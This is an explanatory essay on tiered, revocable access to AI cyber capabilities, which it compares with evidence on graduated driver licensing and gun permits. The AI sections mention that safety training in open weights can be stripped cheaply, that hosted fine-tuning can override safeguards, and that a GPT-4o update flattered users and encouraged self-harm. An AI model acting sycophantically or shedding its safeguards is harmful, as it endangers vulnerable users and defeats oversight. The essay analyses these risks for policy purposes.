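# Graduated, age-tiered and revocable access to powerful AI capabilities

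## What a staged and revocable access regime consists of

An access regime for artificial intelligence is the set of rules and technical controls that determine who may use a capability, under what conditions, and when permission ends. Developers have begun building such regimes for models that can find and exploit software flaws. This skill is dual use, because defenders need it to check whether a system is safe and intruders need it to break in.

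OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to the same request at different levels of access. The user asks for a working exploit for a published flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites, to check that a fix works. A member of the public gets a warning that the request looks risky, or a refusal with an offer of safer help, such as a scanner that detects vulnerable versions. A security professional whom OpenAI has verified gets the exploit, a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, and instructions. If the same professional then asks the model to run the exploit against a live web address, the model refuses. Only users of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant for a smaller group of defenders, get a tool that carries out the attack.

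The model's underlying skill hardly differs between these users. OpenAI trained the first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less than ordinary GPT-5.5, and did not intend it to be much more capable. The professional receives a capability unlock, meaning that OpenAI lifts a restriction for one approved user. Verified users of GPT-5.5 still cannot get help with stealing passwords or deploying malware.

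### The parts of a regime

An access regime can restrict a whole model or only certain kinds of answer from a model that everybody has. In April 2026, only about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to loosen a model's refusals for thousands of verified people. Both are forms of trusted access, a programme that gives vetted users something the public does not get. Unlike a rule about pistols, which covers a physical object, a rule about exploit writing has to separate certain requests from ordinary programming questions. Much of this sorting is done by a blocking classifier, an automated filter that reads requests or answers and stops those in a high-risk category.

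The regime also has tiers, or levels of access, each with its own entry requirements, permitted uses and obligations. In *Multi-Jurisdictional Legal Identity Assurance for Capability Gating*, Kurz (2026) proposes matching the strength of the check to the act, with a contact address for something trivial and stronger proof as the consequences grow. A single gate with the strictest possible check, which Kurz calls flat maximum verification, would be simpler. Kurz objects that it gathers more personal data than most uses require, turns away people who never needed so strict a check, and burdens every visitor to guard against the rarest dangerous case.

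Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, put a similar idea into a formula. They rate an AI system from 1 to 3 on each of four axes: capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in the field where people use it (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). The system's tier is the highest of the four ratings:

T = max{T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S}

The breadth of access, X, runs from 0 (nobody) to 1 (anonymous download by anyone) and must not exceed a bound B(C, A, D, S), which falls as capability (C), autonomy (A) or consequence (D) rises and grows with demonstrated safety (S). Because the bound depends on these properties, a developer cannot get a powerful autonomous agent into the open tier by labelling it educational. Toh and Jain do not estimate B, and their curves are illustrative. Their formula also applies to systems rather than people, so it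 does not specify what a particular applicant for a licence would have to show.

The evidence that applicants supply is itself part of the regime. Under Daybreak, the current version of its programme, OpenAI may ask applicants about their organisation, its security capabilities, their planned defensive work and their identity. Approved users may test only systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell their access or build it into products for outsiders. The resale ban protects the vetting, because checking a company does not vet its customers. Account security matters for much the same reason, since anyone who steals an account gains its owner's permissions. Since June 2026, OpenAI has required individuals with access to its most permissive models to use phishing-resistant logins.

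Vetting assesses a person at one moment, and people lie or change, so a regime also needs to monitor what they do afterwards and have a way to end their access. Revocation is the withdrawal of access, for a time or for good. It requires a definition of misuse, someone to apply it, and a route of appeal, because an honest penetration tester, who breaks into systems with the owner's consent, sends much the same requests as a criminal. Aspen Digital, a technology programme of the Aspen Institute, published a proposal by four Comcast employees that lists five questions any scheme should answer, but none covers how a wrongly excluded user can regain access. The questions are who is eligible, what participants owe, how access widens over time, who coordinates, and who writes the rules, including the thresholds for misuse and the consequences.

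The Comcast paper focuses more on who decides which firms get access. Developers now make that decision in private. The paper argues that this leaves gaps in protection, because no single company knows the equipment in every power grid and telephone network, and that it gives the chosen firms a commercial advantage. Comcast presumably wants access itself, but the point about gaps holds regardless.

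### Age, competence and trustworthiness

A tier can be based on a user's age, demonstrated competence, or the trustworthiness of their identity and purpose. These address different dangers, and much confusion comes from expecting one to address the dangers that another is meant for.

An age limit mainly protects the user, on the assumption that younger people are more easily hurt by a product or less able to judge it. It doesn't involve checking anyone's intentions. A competence test guards against accidents caused by well-meaning people who lack skill. For example, a novice might point a test exploit at the wrong server and take down a hospital's booking system. Checks on identity and purpose are meant to prevent deliberate misuse, or malicious use, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as using something "to intentionally cause harm".

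The skill that makes an honest user safer also makes a dishonest one more dangerous. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sorts the people who might threaten others with a model largely by skill and resources, from ordinary users who rely on published tricks to teams with a developer's means. A test that admitted only experts would keep out unskilled users but admit the most capable attackers, unless something else stopped them.

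Identification lets the developer hold someone to account later and makes it harder for a banned user to return under a new name, but it cannot show that a stated purpose is true. A passport, for example, shows who someone is but not what she intends. Kurz illustrates this gap with a traveller at the border of an imagined society without deception, where the guards believe everything she tells them about herself and may still refuse her entry.

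Daybreak uses all three grounds. Individual applicants must be at least 18, reviewers may ask about security capabilities, and approval depends partly on identity and intended use. A skilled adult fraudster with a genuine passport would meet most of these criteria, so much depends on how well reviewers judge the applicant's purpose and on any monitoring that follows.

### Hosted access and open weights

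Monitoring and revocation both require that users reach the model through the developer. Whether they do depends on the location of the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output.

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls, and users send requests through an account. The developer can record, filter or refuse any request, end a user's access by closing the account, and correct the model for everybody at once. With open weights, the developer publishes the weights, and anyone can run and alter a copy on their own machines. Requests to that copy never reach the developer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) points out that once the weights are downloaded, the developer can no longer update filters, revoke access, watch for abuse or shut the system down.

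Developers can release safeguards with a model's weights, but anyone who has the weights can disable or remove those safeguards. A filter is a separate program that the user can leave switched off. Refusal training is part of the weights, but further training can remove it. Toh and Jain cite an experiment that undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model from Meta, for under $200 of computing.

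*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model. Outsiders found that the new version flattered its users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people were downloading it more than 3 million times a month. If that model had had the same fault, OpenAI could only have published a better one and asked people to switch.

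Developers of open models acknowledge that some safeguards depend on controlling the interface. Tse and colleagues work at Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its own weights. They list know-your-customer checks (verifying who a customer is before service begins), limits on content and oversight of deployment among these safeguards. They also note that an open release reaches every class of user at once, with "no mechanism to admit some actors and exclude others". If a published model later proves unacceptably dangerous, the only remedies they can suggest are ones the rest of society would have to carry out.

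Not everyone can run a published model. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took at least eight high-end processors, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. That cost excludes people who lack the money, whatever their intentions, and nobody can withdraw access from someone who has paid. Tse and colleagues add that one skilled team can strip the safeguards from a model and republish it for everyone else. Hosting a model does not guarantee control either, because some developers let customers retrain a hosted model through a paid service, and that retraining can override the safeguards.

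Open weights also have defensive value. A hospital or a security team can run the model on its own premises, adapt it without anyone's approval, and keep sensitive data in-house. An access regime gives up some of these benefits in exchange for the ability to refuse access.

### History of the idea

Staged release of language models dates from 2019, when OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, an early model that could write coherent paragraphs, for fear of fake news and automated abuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage et al., 2019) describes the release of a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion nine months after the first. OpenAI wanted time to study the risks at each size and to let other people adapt. It watched online forums and found talk of misuse but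 no significant action, though it could not rule out work by states or sophisticated criminals. This is weak evidence for staging, since a harmless model released all at once would have produced the same findings. Meanwhile, outsiders were building equivalent models, and a group at Brown University published one. The stages were set by date, and each version was released to everyone permanently.

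Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, classed the GPT-2 release as mere selective disclosure and proposed structured access instead. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use without holding a copy. Structured access lets people use the tool while withholding the information. It needs controls on use, which determine who may do what, and controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from getting around the controls on use. Shevlane already envisaged tiers for different kinds of user and the blocking of those who break the rules. To the objection that this concentrates power in developers, he replied that governments or independent bodies could set the terms, and that free copies give each user a liberty but no say over how anyone else uses the technology. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed the release options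 on a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, accessible through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. Solaiman also describes a staged release that failed. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days.

### Less harm, or the same harm later or elsewhere

A developer can also stage access to a model before releasing it openly. In August 2026 Z.ai first gave selected security partners access to its model GLM-5.3 in controlled environments, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then broadened access and published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations, so any benefit from the tiers came before publication. Z.ai writes on the model's public page, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber capability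 developed faster than it had expected.

Delaying the release of weights can still be useful. When Z.ai announced the model, it listed 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. A later attacker cannot exploit the flaws that programmers repaired and users patched before the weights came out, so the value of the delay depends on how many were patched by then.

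If one developer refuses someone access, that person may find an equivalent capability in another developer's model, because open models tend to catch up with closed ones. This substitution only moves the harm. A developer's own records of refused requests and closed accounts look the same whether the person gave up, waited a few months or went to a competitor. Determining whether staging reduces harm, or only delays or moves it, therefore requires counting the harm itself, as researchers have done for decades with cars and guns.

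## Graduated driver licensing and its effect on crashes

Graduated driver licensing (GDL) moves new drivers from supervised to restricted to full driving. New Zealand introduced it in 1987, and in 1996 Florida became the first American state to adopt it. Every state now has some version, according to the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). The states adopted GDL at different times and with different rules, so researchers have been able to make many before-and-after comparisons.

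### The three stages

People learn to drive mostly by driving, and their crash risk is highest while they are learning. According to *A contemporary examination of the effect of driver training*, the plan for a randomised trial of driving lessons, the risk peaks in the first two or three months after a new driver gets a licence and reaches adult levels after a year and a half to two years. Risk also depends on the kind of trip. According to *An Australian Lesson in Preventing Teenagers' Driving Mishaps*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, the death rate per mile is more than 50 times higher when American teenagers drive late at night with several friends than when they drive alone by day. Graduated driver licensing is meant to let beginners gain experience on the safer trips first.

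In the learner stage, a new driver may drive only beside a fully licensed adult, who can correct mistakes. North Carolina was one of the first states to adopt all three stages, and UNC School of Government's *Does Graduated Licensing Make Teens Safer Drivers or Just Postpone the Risk?* describes its rules. A 16-year-old in the state must hold a learner's permit for 12 months and log 60 hours of practice, ten of them at night, before getting a licence to drive alone. The 12-month wait also keeps teenagers from driving alone at 15 or soon after turning 16, however well they drive, and much of the later dispute is about this side effect.

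The restricted stage allows unsupervised driving, except on the most dangerous trips. North Carolina's new drivers may drive unsupervised between 5 a.m. and 9 p.m., or at any hour to and from work, with at most one passenger under 21 from outside the family. This lets them learn to drive without supervision while limiting their exposure to night driving and groups of young passengers.

Drivers gain full driving privileges after at least six months in the restricted stage if they have had no conviction for a moving violation in the previous six months. A speeding conviction therefore delays the next stage. Researchers call this contingent advancement. Driving alone after the permitted hours counts as driving without a licence, which is a misdemeanour, while carrying too many passengers brings a fine of up to $100.

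In most American states, none of this applies to someone who first applies for a licence at 18. Northern Ireland set a higher age cutoff in its scheme, which began on 1 October 2026, as Jervis reported in *Extra restrictions on young drivers as UK's first graduated licence scheme launches*. Learner car drivers must now spend at least six months learning, and new drivers under 24 face passenger limits between 11 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to 4NI's *Assembly Approves Graduated Driver Licensing For October Rollout* (2026). New drivers also display a blue "R" plate for two years, as described in nidirect's *Graduated Driver Licensing for newly qualified drivers* (2026). It is too early for crash figures.

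### What the evaluations found

*Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2011) is a Cochrane systematic review of the evidence up to 2009. It covers 34 studies of 21 programmes in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, including two analyses of more than 40 American states. Every study reported fewer crashes. The programmes differed too much for a pooled average, so the reviewers gave medians. Among 16-year-olds, crashes per head of population fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year (range 8% to 27% across five studies). Injury crashes fell by a median of 21% (range 2% to 46%). Crash rates among all teenage drivers generally fell too, by amounts that varied between programmes.

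Later researchers looked at each age separately. In *Meta-Analysis of Graduated Driver Licensing Laws*, Masten, Thomas and colleagues (2015) pooled 14 studies, selected for relevance and quality from the literature since 2001, for NHTSA, the US government's road safety agency. In *Graduated driver licensing and motor vehicle crashes involving teenage drivers*, Zhu, Cummings and colleagues pooled evaluations of single states and provinces, counting only crashes that hurt or killed someone. They had 12 studies for age 16 but only four for age 18, and call their findings exploratory.

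In *Graduated Driver Licensing and Fatal Crashes Involving 16- to 19-Year-Old Drivers*, published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Masten, Foss and Marshall (2011) used quarterly data on fatal crashes in all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1986 to 2007. They compared quarters in which a state had GDL with quarters in which it had none of GDL's main elements. They could not include nonfatal crashes because no national register of them exists.

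The table below gives rate ratios, meaning the crash rate with GDL divided by the rate without it. A ratio of 0.84 means a 16% lower crash rate. The brackets show the 95% confidence interval, and an interval that includes 1.00 is compatible with no effect.

| Study | Crashes counted | Age 16 | Age 17 | Age 18 | Age 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masten, Thomas and colleagues | All severities | 0.84 (0.81–0.88) | 0.89 (0.87–0.91) | 1.00 (0.97–1.02) | 1.00 (0.98–1.01) |
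| Zhu and colleagues | Injury or death | 0.78 (0.72–0.84) | 0.94 (0.93–0.96) | 1.00 (0.95–1.04) | not studied |
| Masten, Foss and Marshall | Fatal; programmes with both night and passenger limits | 0.74 (0.65–0.84) | 0.91 (0.83–1.01) | 1.12 (1.01–1.23) | 1.05 (0.98–1.13) |

All three agree about 16-year-olds, and I don't know of a serious challenge to that result.

 They part over 18-year-olds, where the pooled studies show no change and the national study shows 12% more fatal crashes under the stronger programmes.

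*National Study of Teen Driver Licensing Systems and Graduated Driver Licensing Program* (Masten, 2011), the thesis from which the *JAMA* paper came, deserves some weight because it adjusted for other influences on crashes. Before adjustment, drivers aged 16 to 19 had 47 fatal crashes per 100,000 a year where no GDL elements were in force and 30 under the stronger programmes, and the rate was lower at every age. But American roads changed in other ways over the 22 years studied, so Masten allowed for each state's long-run trend, unemployment, fuel use, speed limits, seat-belt and drink-driving laws, and the crash rates of adult drivers. After adjustment, the reduction at 16 remained, but the apparent reduction at 18 became an increase. A simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed a general improvement in safety to GDL.

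The medical news site MDedge reported that, from 1996 onward, graduated licensing programmes were associated with an estimated 1,348 fewer fatal crashes involving 16-year-old drivers and 1,086 more involving 18-year-olds, or about four extra crashes at 18 for every five avoided at 16. For all drivers aged 16 to 19, the rate ratio for fatal crashes under the stronger programmes was 0.97, with a confidence interval of 0.92 to 1.03, which is consistent with a modest net benefit, no effect or slight harm.

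Fatal crashes, however, involve alcohol and high speed more often than lesser crashes do, and GDL is mainly meant to address inexperience. It may therefore prevent a larger share of ordinary crashes than of fatal ones.

### Better drivers, or fewer of them

The rise at 18 strengthened an older suspicion that GDL keeps teenagers off the road without teaching them much. One way to check is to compare crashes per head with crashes per licensed driver. Suppose 400 of 1,000 sixteen-year-olds have a licence and 40 of them crash in a year. If a new law cuts the licensed group to 300 and 30 of those crash, crashes per head fall by a quarter but crashes per licensed driver stay the same.

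Masten, Thomas and colleagues found that total crashes among 16-year-olds fell by 17% per head but only 7% per licensed driver, and the 7% fall could be due to chance. Among 17-year-olds, the falls were 17% and 5%. An earlier IIHS comparison of 1993 and 2003 found a similar pattern. Fatal crashes per 16-year-old fell, but the rate per 100,000 licensed 16-year-olds was almost unchanged, at 73 in 1993 and 74 in 2003, according to Insurance Journal (2005). Susan Ferguson of IIHS attributed the decline mainly to fewer teenagers getting licences at 16. The comparison combined states with and without GDL, so it is only indirect evidence.

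Licence counts are a blunt tool, since a teenager with a licence may still drive less because of a curfew. Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway (2010), in *Behavioral impact of graduated driver licensing on teenage driving risk and exposure*, found a way to estimate the amount of driving from the crashes themselves. They borrowed it from work on drunk drivers by the economists Levitt and Porter. Let N be the number of teenage drivers on the road for each adult driver, and θ the likelihood that a teenager causes a crash, relative to an adult. If drivers meet at random, the chance that two teenagers meet rises with the square of N. Either driver in a pair can cause the crash. The three kinds of two-car crash should then occur in these proportions:

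teen–teen : teen–adult : adult–adult = θN² : (1 + θ)N : 1

If there is one teenage driver for every ten adult drivers, and teenagers are three times as likely to cause a crash, then for every 10,000 crashes between two adults there will be 4,000 between a teenager and an adult and 300 between two teenagers. If teenage driving halves, those figures drop to 2,000 and 75. If teenagers instead drive as much as before but become as safe as adults, the figures drop to 2,000 and 100. Crashes between a teenager and an adult fall equally in both cases, so only crashes between two teenagers can be used to distinguish less driving from safer driving.

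Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway applied the method to all police-reported crashes in 12 states from 1990 to 2005. They found that GDL reduced crashes among 15- to 17-year-olds by limiting how much they drove, mainly at night, but did not make their driving safer. Teenagers who had been through GDL also drove no better in later years. The researchers' 2008 draft, *Behavioral Impact of Graduated Driver Licensing on Teenage Driving Risk and Exposure*, had reported preliminary signs of a lasting improvement, but the published analysis did not confirm them.

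The model's main weakness is its assumption that drivers meet at random. Teenagers leaving the same party at midnight are more likely to hit each other than the model predicts. A passenger limit or curfew that prevents such gatherings would reduce crashes between teenagers for a reason the model leaves out, which could hide some real improvement in driving. The authors tested how sensitive their results were to this assumption. Their finding is also consistent with the licence figures, which come from quite different data.

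Foss and Masten took a more favourable view of learning after following the crashes of licensed drivers in North Carolina for five years. According to the UNC School of Government, they concluded that young drivers crash more because of inexperience than because of immaturity. If so, supervised experience should help, but Foss and Masten, with Marshall, also suggested why it might help less than expected. A supervised teenager shares the task of driving with the adult in the next seat, and some lessons, such as self-regulation, come only from driving alone. A driver who has spent less time driving alone by 18 may then have some of the trouble that earlier generations had at 16.

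Their other explanation for the rise at 18 is that some teenagers avoid the restrictions by waiting until 18, when they can get a full licence without any graduated stages. AAA Foundation (2014) cites an estimate that about a third of new young drivers wait until 18 or later. It is unclear how many of them wait because of GDL. They may have no car or no need for one, and *Driver licensing and reasons for delaying licensure among young adults ages 18-20* notes that there is little reliable data on when people get their first licence, or on whether that age has changed since GDL began.

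Newer research suggests that people who wait until they are old enough to skip GDL are a real problem. Walshe, Romer and colleagues (2022), in *Licensing Examination and Crash Outcomes Postlicensure in Young Drivers*, studied 136,643 people in Ohio, where applicants under 18 must go through GDL, driver education and professional lessons, and older applicants are exempt. Those who got their licence before 18 did better in the driving test and crashed less in their first year than those who got it at 18, who had the highest crash rate of any group under 25. The programme may not explain this difference, because families who get a child through lessons at 16 may differ from other families in money and access to a car. The lessons may also have reduced crashes more than the graduated stages did. The cause is still unknown, and GHSA's *Causal Factors Associated with Higher Crash Rates Among Young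 Drivers* (2025), from the association of state highway safety offices, describes a project to find out why late starters do worse.

One response is to apply the rules to older beginners as well. New Jersey does this, and Australian states typically cover everyone under 25 (Senserrick, Boufous and colleagues, 2018, *Associations between graduated driver licensing and road trauma reductions*). A teenager has little reason to put off getting a license if avoiding the restrictions means waiting seven years.

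The best recent evidence for a lasting effect also comes from Australia. In July 2007 New South Wales banned first-year drivers from carrying two or more passengers under 21 late at night. Moore and Morris (2024), in *Shaping the Habits of Teen Drivers*, linked individual licence records to crashes and found that the ban more than halved the crashes, injuries and deaths it targeted. Crashes earlier in the evening also fell. Purdue University (2021), where Moore works, reported that the reductions lasted into the second and third years of driving, when the ban no longer applied. There was no difference after the third year, though by then crash rates were a fifth of those in the first year. Moore also found no sign that the ban held back driving skills, probably because it ruled out so few trips.

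This qualifies Karaca-Mandic and Ridgeway's conclusion without overturning it. The young Australians seem to have formed a habit of avoiding a particular kind of outing rather than become better at handling a car. Researchers still commonly attribute the effect of GDL as a whole to reduced exposure. *Promoting transportation safety in adolescence*, the plan for a trial that trains parents and teenagers together, states that GDL works mainly by delaying licences and limiting opportunities to crash.

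Less driving is still a benefit. A 16-year-old who stays home on a Friday night avoids the risk of dying on the road that night, and if a smaller risk returns when she is 18, she has had two more years to mature. But she also misses trips, including those to a job or a friend's house, and crash statistics don't measure that loss.

### Which restrictions matter most

The evidence is much stronger for GDL as a package than for any one rule. States tend to adopt several rules together, and a curfew may have little effect if police don't enforce it. Few evaluations measured whether teenagers knew about the limits or obeyed them. Masten, Thomas and colleagues could not isolate the effect of any single component.

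The limits on night driving and passengers have the best support. *Graduated licensing laws and fatal crashes of teenage drivers* (McCartt, Teoh and colleagues, 2010) compared the fatal crash rates of 15- to 17-year-olds across states from 1996 to 2007, using drivers aged 30 to 59 as a control. The rate was 21% lower under a ban on all teenage passengers, and 7% lower under a limit of one, than with no passenger limit. Night limits starting at 8 p.m. were associated with a 20% lower rate, and the difference shrank steadily with later starting times, to 9% for limits starting after 1 a.m. That pattern is harder to attribute to other causes than a single estimate would be. Getting a licence later also helped, with rates 7% lower for a six-month delay and 13% lower for a one-year delay.

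Masten also found that passenger limits matter, but the pattern was different. Allowing only one passenger for at least six months was associated with 20% fewer fatal crashes among 16-year-olds, while a complete ban of the same length was associated with a smaller reduction that could have been due to chance. Having one friend in the car is probably not safer than having none. More likely, few states had each version of the rule, and other differences between those states affected the estimates. The New South Wales study is more convincing on this point because the state changed one narrow rule and the researchers could measure the exact crashes it covered.

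These comparisons have not shown that requiring practice hours reduces crashes. McCartt and colleagues found no independent effect. Masten found that states requiring 50 to 60 supervised hours had, if anything, 20% more fatal crashes among 18-year-olds than states requiring none. He suspected an artefact and ran the same analysis on drivers aged 40 to 59, whom the requirement could not have affected. The pattern largely disappeared in that group, so its cause was specific to teenagers.

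Yet practice itself probably helps. Virginia Tech's *New study* (2025) reports that teenagers who practised more with a parent or another licensed driver during the permit stage had fewer crashes once they drove alone. A law requiring a logbook may not increase practice, since parents sign the log themselves. The parents who practise most with their teenagers may also be more careful in other ways. A trial that assigns practice or lessons at random would separate the effect of practice from the effect of having careful parents, so the planned driver-training trial is worth waiting for.

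Researchers do not agree that stricter programmes work better. In McCartt and colleagues' comparison, laws that IIHS rated "good" were associated with 30% fewer fatal crashes than laws rated "poor", and laws rated "fair" with 11% fewer. When Masten, Thomas and colleagues pooled evaluations, crashes among 16-year-old drivers fell by 18% under good programmes and by 28% under fair ones. The calculation included only seven good programmes and five fair ones, and the interval for the fair programmes ran from 13% to 41%, so the reversal may be due to chance.

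Penalties may matter as much as the rules. In 2007, Massachusetts introduced stiff penalties for unsupervised night driving by 16- and 17-year-olds and mandatory driver education that covered drowsy driving. Insurance Journal (2015) reported that these drivers' crash rate fell 18.6%, from 16.24 to 13.22 per 100 licence holders. This is one of the few large falls per licensed driver, but the penalties, the lessons and other new restrictions began together, so their effects are hard to separate. The five years after the change also included the recession, which reduced teenage driving across the country.

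### Suspension and revocation

A road authority can take a licence away as well as delay it. Suspension removes the licence for a time, while revocation cancels it, so the driver has to apply again. California's motor vehicle department (California DMV, 2020) summarises research from California and elsewhere that consistently found fewer crashes and convictions among drunk and other high-risk drivers after they lost their licences. McCartt, Geary and Nissen (2002), in *Observational Study of the Extent of Driving While Suspended for Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, describe two decades of studies in which taking licences away deterred both the offenders and drivers in general from driving drunk.

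However, most suspended drivers seem to keep driving, according to a California DMV (2020) report on roadside checkpoints. The DMV estimated that those who do are about three times as likely as other drivers to crash or to cause a fatal crash. Suspension can still reduce crashes, because offenders may drive less often and more carefully to avoid the police, as McCartt, Geary and Nissen note. The threefold risk does not show that suspension failed, since these drivers were dangerous before they lost their licences. A more useful comparison is between their crash rate under suspension and what it would have been if they had kept their licences.

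Nobody knows exactly what share of suspended drivers keep driving. Most of the evidence comes from drivers' own accounts or from new arrests and crashes, so a suspended driver who never attracts attention goes unrecorded. McCartt, Geary and Nissen tried to address this by observing offenders directly, which nobody had done systematically before.

A suspension changes a database entry, but it doesn't physically stop the driver from starting the car, and many suspended drivers keep the plastic card. A card that looks valid can get them past the police if the officer doesn't look up the record. The California checkpoint study was designed to measure how often this happens.

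States also suspend licences for offences unrelated to driving, which prompted NHTSA to commission research on how often people suspended for these offences go on to drive and crash. These people may be safe drivers, so suspending them does little for road safety and gives the police another group to catch.

Milder measures have smaller effects. Masten and Peck (2004), in *Problem driver remediation*, combined results for 106 interventions for problem drivers from 35 sound studies. On average, the interventions reduced crashes by 0.03 standard deviations and violations by 0.06. These effects are small, although crashes are so rare for any one driver that even a worthwhile percentage reduction looks tiny on this scale.

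Researchers examined the records of 40 million drivers in seven large American states, including three million with drink-driving convictions. Half of second offenders put off getting their licences back for more than a year, and a third never got them back (Medical Xpress, 2010). Those who delayed were more likely to reoffend once they had their licences back. Robert Voas, one of the researchers, expected them to crash more too, but the study did not measure that.

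## Firearm licences, age limits and removal orders

Gun licensing is rarely graduated the way driver licensing is. An American state that licenses gun buyers usually has one check, and someone who passes it today can buy the same handguns as someone who has owned them for 20 years. Most of the research therefore tests whether a single check before purchase saves lives.

A few countries come closer to having stages. Canada's ordinary licence covers most rifles and shotguns, and applicants for the restricted class, which includes handguns, must pass a second safety course. People aged 12 to 17 can get a minor's licence to borrow, but not own, a rifle for hunting or target practice. But an adult can take both courses and apply for both classes at once, so the classes depend more on the danger of the gun than on the owner's experience. Since October 2022, Canada has barred most individuals from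 acquiring handguns.

Australian rules for target pistols are more like the rules for young drivers. In New South Wales, a beginner gets a 12-month probationary licence, shoots at a club, and cannot acquire her own pistol in the first six months. Researchers have studied each country's gun laws as a package, but nobody appears to have measured whether the stages themselves reduce harm.

### Permits and checks at the point of sale

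When an American buys a gun from a licensed dealer, the dealer sends the buyer's details to the FBI's instant background check system. The answer normally comes within minutes, according to *Firearm injury hospitalizations and handgun purchaser licensing laws*. If there is no answer after three business days, the dealer may complete the sale. Federal law does not require private sellers to check buyers, though 21 states and the District of Columbia have extended the check to most private handgun sales.

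A permit-to-purchase law requires the buyer to get a licence from an authority, usually the police, before going to any seller. *Firearm Purchaser Licensing Laws and Firearm Deaths Among Adolescents and Emerging Adults* (Crifasi, Topazian and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The police often take fingerprints and search local and state records as well as federal ones, which can reveal a conviction or court order that has not reached the FBI's system. They have more than three days to do this. Dealers and private sellers may sell only to someone with a valid licence, and some states require safety training first.

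Both systems check the buyer, who may not be the person who ends up with the gun. In a straw purchase, someone with a clean record buys a gun for someone who would fail the check. A licence cannot rule this out, because the straw buyer is eligible. But it may deter some people, since a person who would do a friend a favour at a shop counter might hesitate to apply to the police and give fingerprints first. Crifasi and colleagues cite three studies in which states with licensing had fewer guns diverted to crime. After Missouri abolished its licence, police there recovered a larger share of crime guns within a year of sale. Such a short interval often points to a straw purchase or a careless dealer.

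### How synthetic control works

To estimate the effect of a permit law, researchers need to know how many people would have died without it. Comparing states with and without permit laws at a single point in time is a poor way to find out. States with strict laws tend to have low gun ownership, as *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States* points out, so they might have few gun deaths whatever their laws were.

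The synthetic control method instead compares a state that changed its law with a weighted mix of states that did not. Let Y₁ₜ be the homicide rate in year t in the state that changed its law, and Yⱼₜ the rate in comparison state j. The researchers choose weights wⱼ, none negative and adding up to 1, so that the mix follows the real state as closely as possible before the change:

Σ wⱼYⱼₜ ≈ Y₁ₜ for the years before the law

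The estimated effect in any later year is the gap between the real state and the mix:

effect = Y₁ₜ − Σ wⱼYⱼₜ

Suppose states A and B have 5 and 8 homicides per 100,000 people, and a third state has 6. A mix of two-thirds A and one-third B also has a rate of 6, so it can serve as the comparison. The third state then passes a permit law and its rate falls to 5. A stays at 5, but a gang war raises B's rate to 11, which raises the mix to 7. The law's estimated effect is the difference between 7 and 5, or 2 fewer homicides per 100,000, a reduction of 29%. Without the gang war, B would have stayed at 8 and the estimate would have been 1 fewer, or 17%.

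Researchers usually test for chance by repeating the calculation for each comparison state, as if that state had changed its law. If the state that did change its law shows the largest gap among 40 states, chance is an unlikely explanation. The test is much weaker for a state that repeals a permit law, because it can only be compared with states that kept theirs. Crifasi and colleagues had only eight such states to compare with Missouri, so Missouri would show the largest gap 11% of the time by chance alone.

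### Connecticut and Missouri

Connecticut introduced a handgun permit in October 1995, and Missouri repealed its permit law in 2007. If permits save lives, gun deaths should have fallen in Connecticut and risen in Missouri, relative to each state's synthetic control.

*Association between Connecticut's permit-to-purchase handgun law and homicides* (Rudolph, Stuart and colleagues, 2015) studied the first ten years of the Connecticut law. *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* (2015) looked at suicide in both states up to 2012. *Purchaser licensing, point-of-sale background check laws, and firearm homicide and suicide* (McCourt, Crifasi and colleagues) extended the data to 2017 and added Maryland and Pennsylvania, which had introduced point-of-sale checks for all handgun buyers without requiring a licence.

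| Study | Change in the law | Firearm homicide | Firearm suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudolph and colleagues | Connecticut adopts a permit | −40% | not studied |
| *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* | Connecticut adopts a permit | not studied | −15.4% |
| *Effects of changes in permit-to-purchase handgun laws in Connecticut and Missouri* | Missouri repeals its permit | not studied | +16.1% |
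| McCourt and colleagues | Connecticut adopts a permit | −27.8% | −23.2% to −40.5% |
| McCourt and colleagues | Missouri repeals its permit | +47.3% | +23.5% |
| McCourt and colleagues | Maryland and Pennsylvania adopt point-of-sale checks | no consistent change | no consistent change |

The last row matters most for designing a licence. The lack of a consistent effect in Maryland and Pennsylvania is evidence that the method does not make every gun law look effective. The comparison does not show that permits could replace checks on all sales, because McCourt and colleagues' conclusion concerns permits combined with those checks.

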